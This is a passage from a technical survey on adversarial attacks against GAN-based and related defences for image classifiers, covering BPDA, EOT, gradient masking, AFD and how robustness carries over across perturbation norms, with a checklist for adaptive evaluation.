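Suppose the rounding purifier outputs a black pixel where a white one would raise the classifier's loss. BPDA brightens the input pixel a little at a time, and the output stays black until the input passes 0.5. Each gradient is only roughly right, but the errors tend to average out over many steps. The approximation works because a purifier is supposed to return something close to its input. For other operations, the attacker can substitute any smooth function that behaves similarly. The attacker still has to use the real defence in the forward pass, because replacing it there as well made the attack much weaker or useless against two other defences.

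BPDA cut Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 55%, with distortions of up to 0.0051, or about 4.0 in ordinary ℓ2. It was much more effective against PixelDefend, a purifier with a similar aim but a different kind of generative model, cutting its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%. This may be because PixelDefend stays within a small distance of its input, while Defense-GAN redraws the whole image, so treating Defense-GAN as the identity is a cruder approximation.

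### Making the attack survive an imperfect search

Jalal and colleagues went back to searching within the generator's range and dealt with the inaccuracy directly. If the defender's search returns an image near G(z) instead of G(z) itself, the attacker needs a whole neighbourhood of images that the classifier gets wrong. They therefore added random noise τ of a fixed size σ and maximised the average loss:

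$$\max_z\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathcal{L}\Big(C\big(G(z)+\sigma\tfrac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\big),y\Big)\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad\frac{\|G(z)-x\|_2}{784}\le0.0051$$

The loss is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. At each step, the attack averages this loss over 100 noise samples, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attack starts from the generated image closest to x and adjusts a penalty as it runs to keep the distortion within the limit.

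Jalal and colleagues tested two configurations of Defense-GAN on the MNIST test images:

| Configuration of the defence | Search steps | Restarts | Noise size σ in the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in Athalye and colleagues' test | 20,000 | 20 | 0.5 | 3% |
| As Samangouei and colleagues proposed | 200 | 10 | Best of 1 to 3.5 for each image | 5% |

The short search needed more noise because its reconstructions vary more from one run to the next. Trying six noise sizes per image also gives the attacker more chances against a defence with random starts, so a single attempt would probably succeed somewhat less often. Even so, accuracy in the second configuration was 5%, compared with over 90% in the original white-box tests. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also describes Defense-GAN as broken by this work.

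The attack was allowed fairly large perturbations, with an ℓ2 size of up to 4.0. This is almost three times the average change needed to fool an undefended classifier, so these results don't rule out some protection against much smaller perturbations. But it is less than half the ℓ2 size of an FGSM attack that changes every pixel by 0.3, which the Defense-GAN paper had claimed its defence could withstand.

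### Searching for pairs of generated images

The attack on Defense-GAN grew out of a more general one that doesn't start from a real image. Suppose that a real image and its attacked version are at most ε apart, and that each lies within η of its reconstruction, which is a generated image. The two reconstructions are then at most 2η + ε apart. If Invert-and-Classify labels the real and attacked images differently, the classifier must label their reconstructions differently. Jalal and colleagues search directly for pairs of generated images that are this close but that the classifier labels differently.

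The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a pair of generated images may not be near any real image. On CelebA, 93% of the pairs found met the distance limit, and the classifier gave different labels in 57% of those. The complete defence gave both images in each pair the same label, again because the projection was imperfect.

Jalal and colleagues then used these pairs to train a more robust MNIST classifier. They started with a classifier trained on PGD attacks and repeated two stages about ten times. The first was a single update that penalised the classifier for treating the images in each of 50 pairs differently, and the second was five epochs of ordinary PGD training. The generator came from a variational autoencoder, so the method used no discriminator. The table shows accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

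| ℓ2 budget | PGD training | TRADES | With pairs of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.9% | 91.9% | 96.3% |
| 2.5 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 95.2% |

The second row casts some doubt on the gain at a budget of 1.5, though the gain may be real. When the budget was raised by two thirds, the other classifiers lost 14 and 22 points of accuracy, while this one lost only about one. Either it is unusually robust or PGD is getting stuck. Raising the budget until accuracy reaches zero, or using a query-based attack, would help to tell which.

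### APE-GAN, whose gradient is easy to compute

Shen and colleagues reported that APE-GAN resisted five attacks, but those attacks targeted the classifier alone. APE-GAN cleans an image in one pass through an ordinary network, so an attacker can differentiate through it without BPDA. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, did this with their existing ℓ2 attack, changing it only to compute the logits from the cleaned image G(x′) instead of from x′.

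The attack succeeded on all of the first 1,000 test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as its target. On MNIST, the defence raised the mean distortion by only 6%, from 2.04 to 2.17. On CIFAR-10 it raised it by two thirds, from 0.43 to 0.72, but a distortion of 0.72 is still tiny. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, it would change each by about 3 levels out of 255.

Carlini and Wagner also found that APE-GAN's generator amplified the attack's perturbations. The cleaned images were about 35% further from the originals than the attacked images were, and faint lines in the attack became more pronounced. Nothing in APE-GAN's training prevents this, because the generator learned to remove FGSM perturbations aimed at a classifier and was not trained on perturbations aimed at itself.

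Keeping a purifier's weights secret helps little. MagNet's designers claimed robustness only against an attacker who doesn't know the weights of its autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders, made images that fooled all of them, and tested the images against a defence that used different autoencoders. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. MagNet also has detectors that reject suspicious inputs, so the attack included a second loss term that penalised any detector score above its threshold.

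### GanDef and its discriminator

GanDef has no purifier, and its standard version discards the discriminator after training. PGD on the classifier therefore attacks the complete defence, with no search or rounding step to obstruct the gradients. Liu and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | PGD training | GanDef | GanDef-Comb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 84.1% | 64.0% |
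| FGSM | 56.2% | 54.1% | 87.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 51.5% | 49.2% | 80.4% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 48.3% | 45.6% | 73.6% |

The first two columns look credible because accuracy falls steadily as the attack gets stronger. GanDef gains two points on clean images and loses two to three under attack, so it trades a little robustness for slightly better clean accuracy. On MNIST under 80 steps of PGD, it scored 93.6%, half a point below PGD training. Liu and colleagues ran only white-box gradient attacks, so their results can't be compared with results under black-box attacks, the comparison that revealed Defense-GAN's weakness.

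GanDef-Comb, which scores a success whenever its discriminator flags an attack, needs a different test. Liu and colleagues describe attacks that raise the classifier's loss, but none that also try to get past the discriminator. An attacker who knew about the discriminator would maximise something like

$$J(x+\delta,y)+\lambda\log q_D\big(\text{clean}\,|\,C(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term pushes the classifier towards a wrong label, and the second pushes the discriminator towards classifying the logits C(x + δ) as those of a clean image. Both networks are differentiable, so PGD can optimise the sum directly.

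An attack on GanDef-Comb succeeds only if the classifier is wrong and the discriminator doesn't flag the image. The score under an adaptive attack would therefore lie somewhere between 73.6% and the classifier's own robust accuracy, which is at most 45.6%. The loss of 20 points on clean images would remain.

Results from another detector suggest that the lower end is realistic. Athalye and colleagues studied a detector that uses the distances between an image's internal features and those of its neighbours. Without using any knowledge of the detector, they made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them as clean, compared with 98% of unmodified images. GanDef's discriminator receives only logits, and a confidently misclassified image can have logits much like those of a clean image from the class it was mistaken for.

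### Wang and Yu's attacker network under stronger tests

Wang and Yu tested their classifiers with ten steps of PGD, each a quarter of the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, training against a generator did three points better than PGD training, but PGD training did better in a network ten times as wide.

| Data and network | Trained against a generator: FGSM | Trained against a generator: PGD | PGD-trained: FGSM | PGD-trained: PGD |
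|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7% | 87.1% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 44.3% | 47.6% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 73.8% | 49.6% | 67.9% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-100, wide network | 57.2% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 38.4% |

The wide PGD-trained network leads by almost 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on CIFAR-100, despite lower accuracy on clean images. The small network probably lacked the capacity to fit PGD attacks well, which made the generator-based method look better by comparison. Wang and Yu themselves conclude that PGD training usually works best against white-box attacks.

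The gap between FGSM and PGD is also much larger for the classifiers trained against a generator. On SVHN, accuracy fell from 91.5% under FGSM to 38.0% under PGD. This suggests that the loss curves sharply within the budget, in which case ten coarse PGD steps may stop well short of the worst perturbation. The gap also fits the inequality R_G ≤ R_adv, since training keeps the loss low for a generator's perturbations and PGD can search beyond them. It is not one of the four signs of gradient masking, because PGD ought to be stronger than FGSM.

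On CIFAR-10, NATTACK's queries already reduce accuracy to about 1.5%, so the 44.3% figure greatly overstates the defence's robustness. A better white-box test would use hundreds of smaller steps, several random starts, and a loss based on logits instead of cross-entropy. Longer attacks alone can make a large difference, as they did for Baytaş and Deb's classifier.

### Evidence that realistic output makes attacks harder

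The failures of Defense-GAN and APE-GAN don't prove that every purifier of this kind is worthless. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, attacked purifiers that compress an image, discarding some of its detail, and then rebuild it. They compared models with low and high realism, meaning how closely the distribution of rebuilt images matches that of natural ones. Realism differs from distortion, which measures how far each rebuilt image is from its own original. The models' training loss has the form

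$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rate}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{D}-\beta\,\mathcal{R}$$

The first term measures the size of the compressed file, D is distortion and R is realism. A larger β makes the model generate plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, in place of what compression removed.

Räber and colleagues placed purifiers in front of an ImageNet classifier and tested them with white-box PGD and several adaptive attacks. They used BPDA, approximating the purifier with either the identity or a neural network trained to imitate it. Another attack was designed to make the purifier distort the image as much as possible, regardless of the classifier's output. For models with adjustable realism, they also computed gradients at one realism setting and attacked the model at another. The table gives each model's lowest accuracy under the attacks they ran on it, with ten steps and an ℓ∞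 budget of 4/255. They attacked MRIC only with PGD, using the purifier's true gradients.

| Compression model | Low realism: clean | Low realism: attacked | High realism: clean | High realism: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior (low), HiFiC (high) | 78.7% | 1.0% | 61.5% | 11.8% |
| MRIC | 52.8% | 26.7% | 63.1% | 39.0% |
| CRDR | 46.0% | 16.3% | 61.7% | 34.5% |

High realism improves accuracy under attack in every row. It also raises clean accuracy for MRIC and CRDR, but that doesn't fully explain the improvement, because CRDR also keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack at high realism (56%) than at low realism (35%).

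Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. White-box PGD had no effect on its accuracy, but BPDA with the imitation network cut it to 1.0%. Replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers gave almost the same result as using the real gradient, so the gradient contained no useful information. The most effective attacks on CRDR at this budget were those that used true gradients, as expected of a defence that doesn't mask them.

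A 10-step attack still overstated robustness. On 5,000 images, the accuracy of high-realism CRDR under white-box PGD fell from 36.1% with 10 steps to 23.3% with 50, 20.8% with 100 and 19.2% with 400. The high-realism setting lost almost half its accuracy but remained more accurate than the low-realism setting, which fell from 16.2% to 7.7%. With a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 400 steps, even the high-realism setting was only 1.3% accurate.

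Räber and colleagues conclude that realism, not gradient masking, makes the attacks harder, but their evidence only partly supports this. The loss around attacked images was about six times as rough with CRDR as without it, at both realism settings, and at the largest budget, attacks using the imitation network sometimes worked better than attacks using the true gradients. There is therefore some masking, though realism doesn't seem to increase it. When they put CRDR in front of 11 classifiers that were already robust, it lowered accuracy every time. Athalye and colleagues had similarly found that PixelDefend added nothing to a classifier trained on PGD attacks.

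These results are also only loosely connected to GANs. Models are often trained for realism with a discriminator, but of the models they tested, Räber and colleagues explicitly describe only HiFiC as trained with a GAN. MRIC uses a "conditional generator" and CRDR builds on MRIC, so both probably had a discriminator too, though the paper doesn't state this. HiFiC was the weakest of the three high-realism models, and it differs from Hyperprior in more than realism. The results for MRIC and CRDR are better evidence because each runs the same network at both settings. They suggest that realistic output is useful in a purifier, whatever method produced it.

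Compressing and rebuilding an image several times in a row looked like a strong defence until Räber and colleagues computed the attack through fewer rounds than the defender used. Accuracy then dropped significantly. An attacker can often get a better gradient from a shortened version of a defence than from the full one, which is relevant to Defense-GAN's long search.

### A checklist for an adaptive evaluation

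The following steps combine the advice of Athalye and colleagues and of Carlini and Wagner with the failures described above.

1. State the claim precisely, with the norm, the budget, the expected accuracy and what the attacker knows. The attacker should at least know the architecture and training method and be able to send queries.
2. Attack the whole system. Compute the loss after the purifier, and add a term for every discriminator or threshold that can reject an input.
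3. If a component has no usable gradient, try BPDA with the identity, a trained imitation of the component, and a shortened version of any long loop.
4. If the defence contains a generator, search for adversarial examples within its range. If it trained against an attacker network, train a new one against the finished classifier.
5. Average the gradient over the defence's randomness, and repeat the final test to see how often each attacked image succeeds.
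6. Increase the number of steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. Don't count slow attacks as robustness.
7. Check for the four signs of gradient masking. In particular, raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero, and include surrogate and query attacks.
8. If the defence changes in response to an attack, design a new attack for the new version.

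## Testing whether robustness carries over to other kinds of attack

A defender can't try every attack, so any claim of robustness assumes that results carry over from the attacks in the test to attacks outside it. This differs from transfer between models, where the attacked image stays the same and the target changes. Carry-over can mean four things:

- to more steps of the same attack
- to a larger budget
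- to another norm
- to changes that no norm bound describes, such as rotating an image or shifting it sideways

Giving an attack more steps improves its search but does not permit any new perturbations, so a defence that fails against the longer attack was never robust within its own budget. A larger budget permits larger changes in every direction, while a different norm changes the shape of the set of permitted perturbations. Rotating a digit by a few degrees can change the pixels along its edges by almost their full range, which is a large change in any norm, yet a person still reads the same digit.

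### Which kinds each defence tested

*Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues, 2020) reports the broadest tests. Its method, AFD, trains a classifier against a discriminator that takes the classifier's features as input, much as GanDef's discriminator takes logits.

| Defence | More steps | Larger budget | Another norm | Rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | No | Yes, with FGSM | ℓ2, with a short Carlini-Wagner attack | No |
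| Wang and Yu's attacker network | 1 and 10 steps | No | No | No |
| Robustness-via-Synthesis | 1 to 100 steps | Up to 20/255 | Probably not | No |
| AFD | AutoAttack instead of longer PGD | Yes, with nine attacks | ℓ1 and ℓ2 | No |

Baytaş and Deb list the Carlini-Wagner attack as an ℓ2 attack, but they probably kept the ℓ∞ limit and changed only the attacker's loss. They give every attack a maximum perturbation of 8/255, or about 0.03. As an ℓ2 limit, that is far below the average of 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner's original attack needed to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

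Their results still show most clearly what extra steps can do. The table compares their CIFAR-10 classifier with one trained using Mądry and colleagues' PGD method.

| Attack | Robustness-via-Synthesis | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 80.0% | 62.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69.0% | 49.7% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 57.5% | 45.9% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 48.6% | 45.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 20 steps | 41.2% | 47.0% |
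| Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | 27.5% | 46.5% |

PGD training used 7-step attacks, and its robustness carried over well to longer ones, with accuracy falling by only four points when the attack grew to 100 steps. Robustness-via-Synthesis led PGD training by 17 points under FGSM but ended 19 points behind. It held up much better on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy under the longest Carlini-Wagner attack was 38.3%, compared with 22.9% for PGD training, so the collapse isn't inevitable for this kind of defence.

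Baytaş and Deb also raised the budget to 20/255 and found that their classifier stayed well ahead of one trained with PGD. But they used 20-step PGD, a weak attack that had already overstated their classifier's accuracy by nine points at the original budget, and raising the budget doesn't correct that weakness.

### Purifiers that never see an attack

Defense-GAN's generator trains only on clean images, so the defence involves no assumptions about how an attacker made an image. Samangouei and colleagues therefore argued that it can defend against any attack. Training without attacks also keeps the generator from overfitting to a particular one.

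The argument applies to only some purifiers. APE-GAN trains on FGSM images, and its error rate rose sharply when the attack exceeded the perturbation budget used in training. Several recent purifiers also train on attacked images. Even Defense-GAN has search settings whose best values depend on the attack.

Samangouei and colleagues contrasted their method with adversarial training, which they said adapts poorly to unfamiliar attacks. They trained classifiers on FGSM images with a budget of 0.15 and attacked them at 0.3. Compared with training at the full 0.3, training with the smaller budget lowered accuracy in 11 of 16 combinations of dataset, classifier and surrogate, by up to 34 points, and raised it in the other five.

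Samangouei and colleagues' other evidence that robustness fails to generalise is weaker. On MNIST, the FGSM-trained classifiers kept only 1% to 28% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack. But that attack doesn't limit the size of the perturbation to a fixed budget, so low accuracy under it doesn't show that robustness fails to carry over.

For Defense-GAN itself, they varied the budget of a black-box FGSM attack while keeping 400 search steps and ten restarts.

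| Budget ε (ℓ∞) | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98.6% | 88.4% |
| 0.15 | 98.4% | 82.7% |
| 0.20 | 97.7% | 74.9% |
| 0.25 | 96.4% | 63.8% |
| 0.30 | 93.1% | 51.3% |

Accuracy declines smoothly, without the sudden drop seen with APE-GAN, but each increase in the perturbation budget lowers it more than the last. On Fashion-MNIST the successive losses are about 6, 8, 11 and 13 points. The earlier picture of a flat range helps explain this. Projection onto the range keeps about 16% of the length of a random perturbation, whatever its size, so the purifier shrinks perturbations without capping them. On MNIST the part that remains grows from about 0.45 to 1.3 in ℓ2 as the budget triples. People also find the Fashion-MNIST images hard to recognise at 0.3, so the purifier is not responsible for all of the decline. These results are for one-step attacks through a surrogate, and adaptive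 attacks later reduced accuracy far more.

A more serious problem with the argument is that projection removes only changes that the generator cannot produce. An MNIST generator is unlikely to produce a lone white pixel in a corner, so projection should remove it. But handwriting slants naturally, so a good generator can produce slanted sevens, and the search will return a slightly rotated digit almost unchanged. If the rotation is larger than any in the training data, the search returns whichever familiar digit has the closest pixels, and that digit may belong to another class. Samangouei and colleagues tested no rotations, so the claim that projection won't undo them is a prediction, but the method gives little reason to expect otherwise.

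### Discriminators that match clean and attacked features

The argument for feature discriminators is different. If attacked features can't be distinguished from clean ones, the classifier should treat them alike, whichever attack produced them. AFD is the most complete attempt to build a method on this idea and support it with theory.

The feature extractor F is the whole network except its last layer, and the classifier C is that last layer. The discriminator D reads the features together with the image's correct label. Each batch goes through four steps:

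1. Attack every image x with PGD to get x′.
2. Update F and C to lower cross-entropy on the clean images.
3. Update D to tell the features of x from those of x′.
4. Update F so that D takes the attacked features for clean ones.

With labels y and m images in the batch, the loss for the last step is

$$L_F=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\big(1+e^{-D(F(x'_i),\,y_i)}\big)$$

This method differs from GanDef in two ways. Attacked images never enter the classification loss, so all the protection has to come through the discriminator. The discriminator is also given the label, so it can detect the swap of threes and sevens that GanDef's discriminator would miss.

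The theory comes from domain adaptation. Bashivan and colleagues treat clean and attacked images as two domains and apply a standard bound to a classifier h that reads the features:

$$e_{\text{attacked}}(h)\le e_{\text{clean}}(h)+\tfrac12\,d+c,\qquad d=2\sup_{g}\big|P_{\text{clean}}[g=1]-P_{\text{attacked}}[g=1]\big|$$

Here e is an error rate, and each g marks the features on which some pair of classifiers disagree. Suppose the clean error is 5%, and for every g, the fractions of clean and attacked features it marks differ by at most 0.2. Then half of d is at most 0.2, and the error under attack is at most 25% plus c.

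In the underlying theorem, the constant c is the lowest total error that one classifier could achieve on the two domains together. When an attack swaps threes and sevens, the two sets of features match perfectly, so d is 0. The clean error can also be 0, even though every attacked image gets the wrong label. The bound still holds, but only because c is 1. The value of c also depends on the features, which keep changing during training, and training does not measure it. AFD avoids this failure by giving the discriminator the label. If attacked and clean features match within every class, the classifier must make errors at the same rate on both.

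That conclusion holds for the attacks in the batch, but Bashivan and colleagues argue that it should extend to others. They reason that adversarial training uses attacks that only approximate the worst case, so it minimises an underestimate of the true error, whereas AFD lowers an upper bound. But that bound applies only to the images that PGD produced, and a better attack would produce different images with their own value of d. A trained discriminator can also only underestimate d, since a better one might separate the features more cleanly.

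They have one piece of evidence that the method extends beyond the attack used in training. They used a discriminator trained on PGD at a single budget to estimate d for other attacks and budgets, and the estimates closely tracked the gap between clean and attacked error. Unfamiliar attacks therefore seem to disturb the features in ways the discriminator can detect, but predicting where a classifier will fail does not prevent the failure.

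### What happened to AFD under unseen attacks

Bashivan and colleagues trained only on ℓ∞ PGD and tested with nine attacks. Their CIFAR-10 tests used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 and an ℓ2 budget of 1.

| Training method | Clean | PGD (ℓ∞) | Carlini-Wagner (ℓ2) | AutoAttack (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.9% | 40.1% | 40.3% | 36.1% |
| TRADES | 81.9% | 53.3% | 40.2% | 43.5% |
| AFD, original GAN losses | 86.8% | 44.4% | 50.9% | 34.5% |
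| AFD, Wasserstein losses | 86.0% | 59.4% | 62.4% | 37.3% |

AutoAttack uses the same perturbation norm as training, so it tests the easiest kind of carry-over. The Wasserstein version of AFD loses 22 points of accuracy when the attack changes from PGD to AutoAttack, compared with 4 for PGD training and 10 for TRADES. Its lead over PGD training shrinks from 19 points under PGD to about one under AutoAttack, where TRADES overtakes it.

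Bashivan and colleagues measured robustness to each attack as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget, scaled so that 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-10, AFD scored 0.56 under ℓ∞ PGD, 0.54 under ℓ2 PGD and 0.66 under ℓ1 PGD, against 0.28, 0.20 and 0.44 for PGD training. Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, AFD's lead in ℓ∞, the norm it trained on, shrank to 0.24 against 0.22. Its leads in ℓ1 and ℓ2 would otherwise be excellent evidence that robustness carries over to new norms, but they may be no more solid, and the paper gives no separate AutoAttack results for those norms.

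AFD's leads were also much smaller on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, AFD scored 0.18 under ℓ∞ PGD, compared with 0.13 for PGD training, and on a reduced version of ImageNet both methods scored 0.10.

The discriminator contributed to AFD's robustness. When Bashivan and colleagues replaced it on MNIST with a penalty on the distance between each image's clean and attacked features, accuracy under attack was only about 80%, and the robustness carried over poorly to stronger and unfamiliar attacks. They acknowledge that AFD isn't guaranteed to withstand attacks they didn't try.

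### Four attacker networks with nearly the same result

In principle, an attacker network could help robustness carry over to other kinds of attack by showing the classifier a wide variety of perturbations. Comparing Wang and Yu's four CIFAR-10 generators could show whether the kind of generator matters.

| Generator | Undefended classifier under this generator | Jointly trained classifier: clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD from an undefended surrogate |
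|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, reads the image | 31.1% | 88.7% | 67.3% | 33.6% | 74.2% |
| Large, reads the image | 6.1% | 89.1% | 67.1% | 33.4% | 74.4% |
| Reads noise | 45.3% | 89.7% | 69.4% | 35.2% | 76.0% |
| Reads the label | 11.2% | 88.7% | 67.1% | 37.7% | 77.8% |

Although the generators differ greatly as attackers, the classifiers trained against them are almost equally robust. The label-conditioned generator, which has only ten patterns at any moment, produced the classifier most robust to PGD. Varying the pattern from image to image therefore seems to have added very little robustness.

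One explanation, suggested by Wang and Yu, is that all four generators may have learned similar perturbations because they end in similar decoders, the layers that turn an internal code into a perturbation. Alternatively, the useful variety may come from changes during training. Even a generator with ten patterns keeps changing them as the classifier adapts, so the classifier trains on many patterns over a long run. Saving the perturbations during training and comparing them across images, rounds and generators would help to separate these explanations.

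Baytaş and Deb measured the variety of perturbations produced by their generator, which takes noise as input. They made 100 perturbations of each test image and measured how far the perturbed images' features were from the clean image's features. The average distance fell during training, as they had hoped, while the spread stayed about the same. But the finished classifier performed poorly against other generators. Under AdvGAN, an attack that trains a new generator against the finished classifier, it scored 72.4%, a loss of 22 points, while the PGD-trained classifier scored 85.0%, a loss of two points.

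In Wang and Yu's earlier comparison, too, PGD training protected well against generators, but training against a generator protected poorly against PGD, as the inequality R_G ≤ R_adv suggests. ZK-GanDef, which trains on random noise, relies even more on robustness carrying over from weaker perturbations to stronger ones.

### Trade-offs between types of perturbation

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data, robustness to one kind of perturbation rules out robustness to another. In those cases, better training can't make robustness carry over.

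The example has two classes, plus and minus. Each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the class. It also has many weak features, say 10,000. Each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.02 for plus or −0.02 for minus. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, but the sum of all of them averages +200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the class about 98% of the time.

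An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can shift every weak feature to the other class's average but can barely change the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature but then has no budget left to change the weak ones. If an input's strong feature points to plus and its weak features point to minus, it could be a plus after the ℓ∞ attack or a minus after the ℓ1 attack, and the two cases look identical. No classifier can get both right, so any classifier's error averaged over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than always guessing the same class.

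A similar proof covers rotations and shifts, which can move the strong feature to a position where it is hard to distinguish from the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh stress that real images are far more complicated than the setting of these proofs. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the conflicts that the proofs show can exist matter in practice.

On CIFAR-10, a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks was much less robust to other kinds of attack. It kept 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks with the budget used in training, 4/255. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose for each image between ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 attack with a budget of about 7.8. It fell to 8.7% when the choice was between ℓ∞ and rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to 3 pixels. Under rotations and shifts alone, the network scored about 9% (calculated from the published averages), only slightly better than the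 5.9% of an undefended network.

Robustness carried over much better from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ attacks than from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. A network trained on ℓ1 attacks kept 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, while one trained on rotations and shifts kept none.

Training on two kinds of attack at once greatly improved robustness. The best network for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 together scored 61.1% when the attacker could choose between them, about five points below what two separate networks achieved, each against the attack it was trained on. The best network for ℓ∞ and rotations scored 65.7%, but this robustness didn't carry over to mixtures. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a partial rotation with a partial ℓ∞ attack under one shared budget, accuracy dropped to 56.0%.

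Tramèr and Boneh's results on MNIST are directly relevant to AFD. Their network trained on ℓ∞ attacks learned to ignore any pixel darker than a threshold near the attack budget. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an ℓ∞ attack can't raise them above the threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can, by concentrating its budget on a few pixels, but the gradient below the threshold is zero, so PGD has nothing to guide it towards those changes. The network therefore looked robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks until Tramèr and Boneh used attacks that need no gradients. A network trained on all three norms still had the problem, and its accuracy under gradient-free attacks was only 52%.

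AFD's most striking result on MNIST was a score of 0.55 under ℓ1 PGD, compared with 0.19 for PGD training. AFD, too, was trained on ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3, and Bashivan and colleagues relied on gradient attacks for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 tests. Such thresholds could account for part of the 0.55.

### Current figures for unseen norms

Recent purifiers have much better reported results. Dou and colleagues' AMRM-Pure, which isn't a GAN, hides patches of an image, rebuilds them with a trained model, and adjusts the image to lower the rebuilding error. The strongest version rebuilds the patches with a diffusion model and is trained further on ℓ∞ attacks against the purifier and classifier together, so ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks are unseen. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

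| Purifier | Tuned on ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | ℓ1, budget 12 | ℓ2, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | No | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | Yes | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| AMRM-Pure, diffusion version | Yes | 62.1% | 65.1% | 73.6% |

The clearest evidence that robustness carries over comes from comparing AMRM-Pure with and without tuning on ℓ∞ attacks. Tuning raised its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 50.6% to 62.1%. Most of that gain carried over to ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in tuning, with accuracy rising from 64.5% to 73.6%.

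The reliability of each figure depends on the attack used. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tests were demanding. Dou and colleagues used 200 steps of PGD on 512 images, with exact gradients through the purifier averaged over 20 random runs. They don't name the ℓ1 attack, although the choice of attack matters most for that norm. The standard ℓ1 version of PGD changes a single pixel value per step, and Tramèr and Boneh found it so inefficient that they designed a replacement. Their ℓ∞-trained network kept only about 19% accuracy under a smaller ℓ1 budget. The defences and training budgets are too different for a direct comparison, but I would read the 65.1% for ℓ1 as an upper limit until someone repeats the test with a named attack.

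Different parts of the paper give the larger classifier's accuracy under the same ℓ2 budget as 69.6%, 73.6% and 75.5%. With 512 images, sampling error is about two points, which explains only some of the spread. The higher accuracy under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞ is also unsurprising, because the tuning could include perturbations well above the ℓ2 budget of 1. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 1.74.

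The ℓ∞ score also depends on the number of time steps in the diffusion model. It is 62.1% at 25 steps, but 58.2% at 30 and 51.3% at 20, which is barely above the untuned version's 50.4%. If 25 was chosen using scores under this same attack, part of the ℓ∞ result comes from fitting the step count to the attack.

### Designing a carry-over test

Keeping an attack out of training is therefore not enough. It has to stay out of tuning too, which includes choosing search steps, restarts, detection thresholds and the moment to stop training. A defender could divide the attacks like this before starting:

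| Stage | Attacks in use | What the defender may still change |
|---|---|---|
| Training | ℓ∞ PGD | The weights |
| Tuning | ℓ∞ PGD and an ℓ2 attack | Settings and thresholds |
| Final test | ℓ1 attacks, rotations and shifts, mixtures | Nothing |

The final test should hold out whole attack families. PGD and PGD with momentum are different algorithms, but both use gradients to find ℓ∞-bounded perturbations, so training a defence against one is in effect training it against the other. Several of AFD's nine attacks were similarly related.

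Before testing other kinds of attack, the defender should measure robustness in the training norm, using AutoAttack and more attack steps until accuracy stops falling. AFD's lead disappeared under these stronger tests. Each new norm then needs an attack built for it. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ1 attack changes all the pixels with the largest gradients at once, and they paired their gradient attacks with others that use only the model's predicted label. Rotations are easier to test because a computer can try every small rotation and shift without using gradients, so gradient masking can't hide a weakness. All of these attacks should run through the complete defence, as any adaptive attack would.

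An undefended network and a PGD-trained one should be tested with the same attacks and budgets as the defended network, and the defender should fix those budgets in advance. For example, a score of 9% under rotations is hard to interpret without knowing that an undefended network scores 6%. The main result should be the share of images that survive every attack, reported with the score for each attack family, since an average can hide a family against which the defence does nothing.

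A held-out attack family gives a fair test only once. If the defender changes the purifier because it scored poorly under rotations, rotations have become part of the tuning, and the next version needs to be tested on a family that nobody has used yet.

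## Choosing between a GAN-based defence and the alternatives

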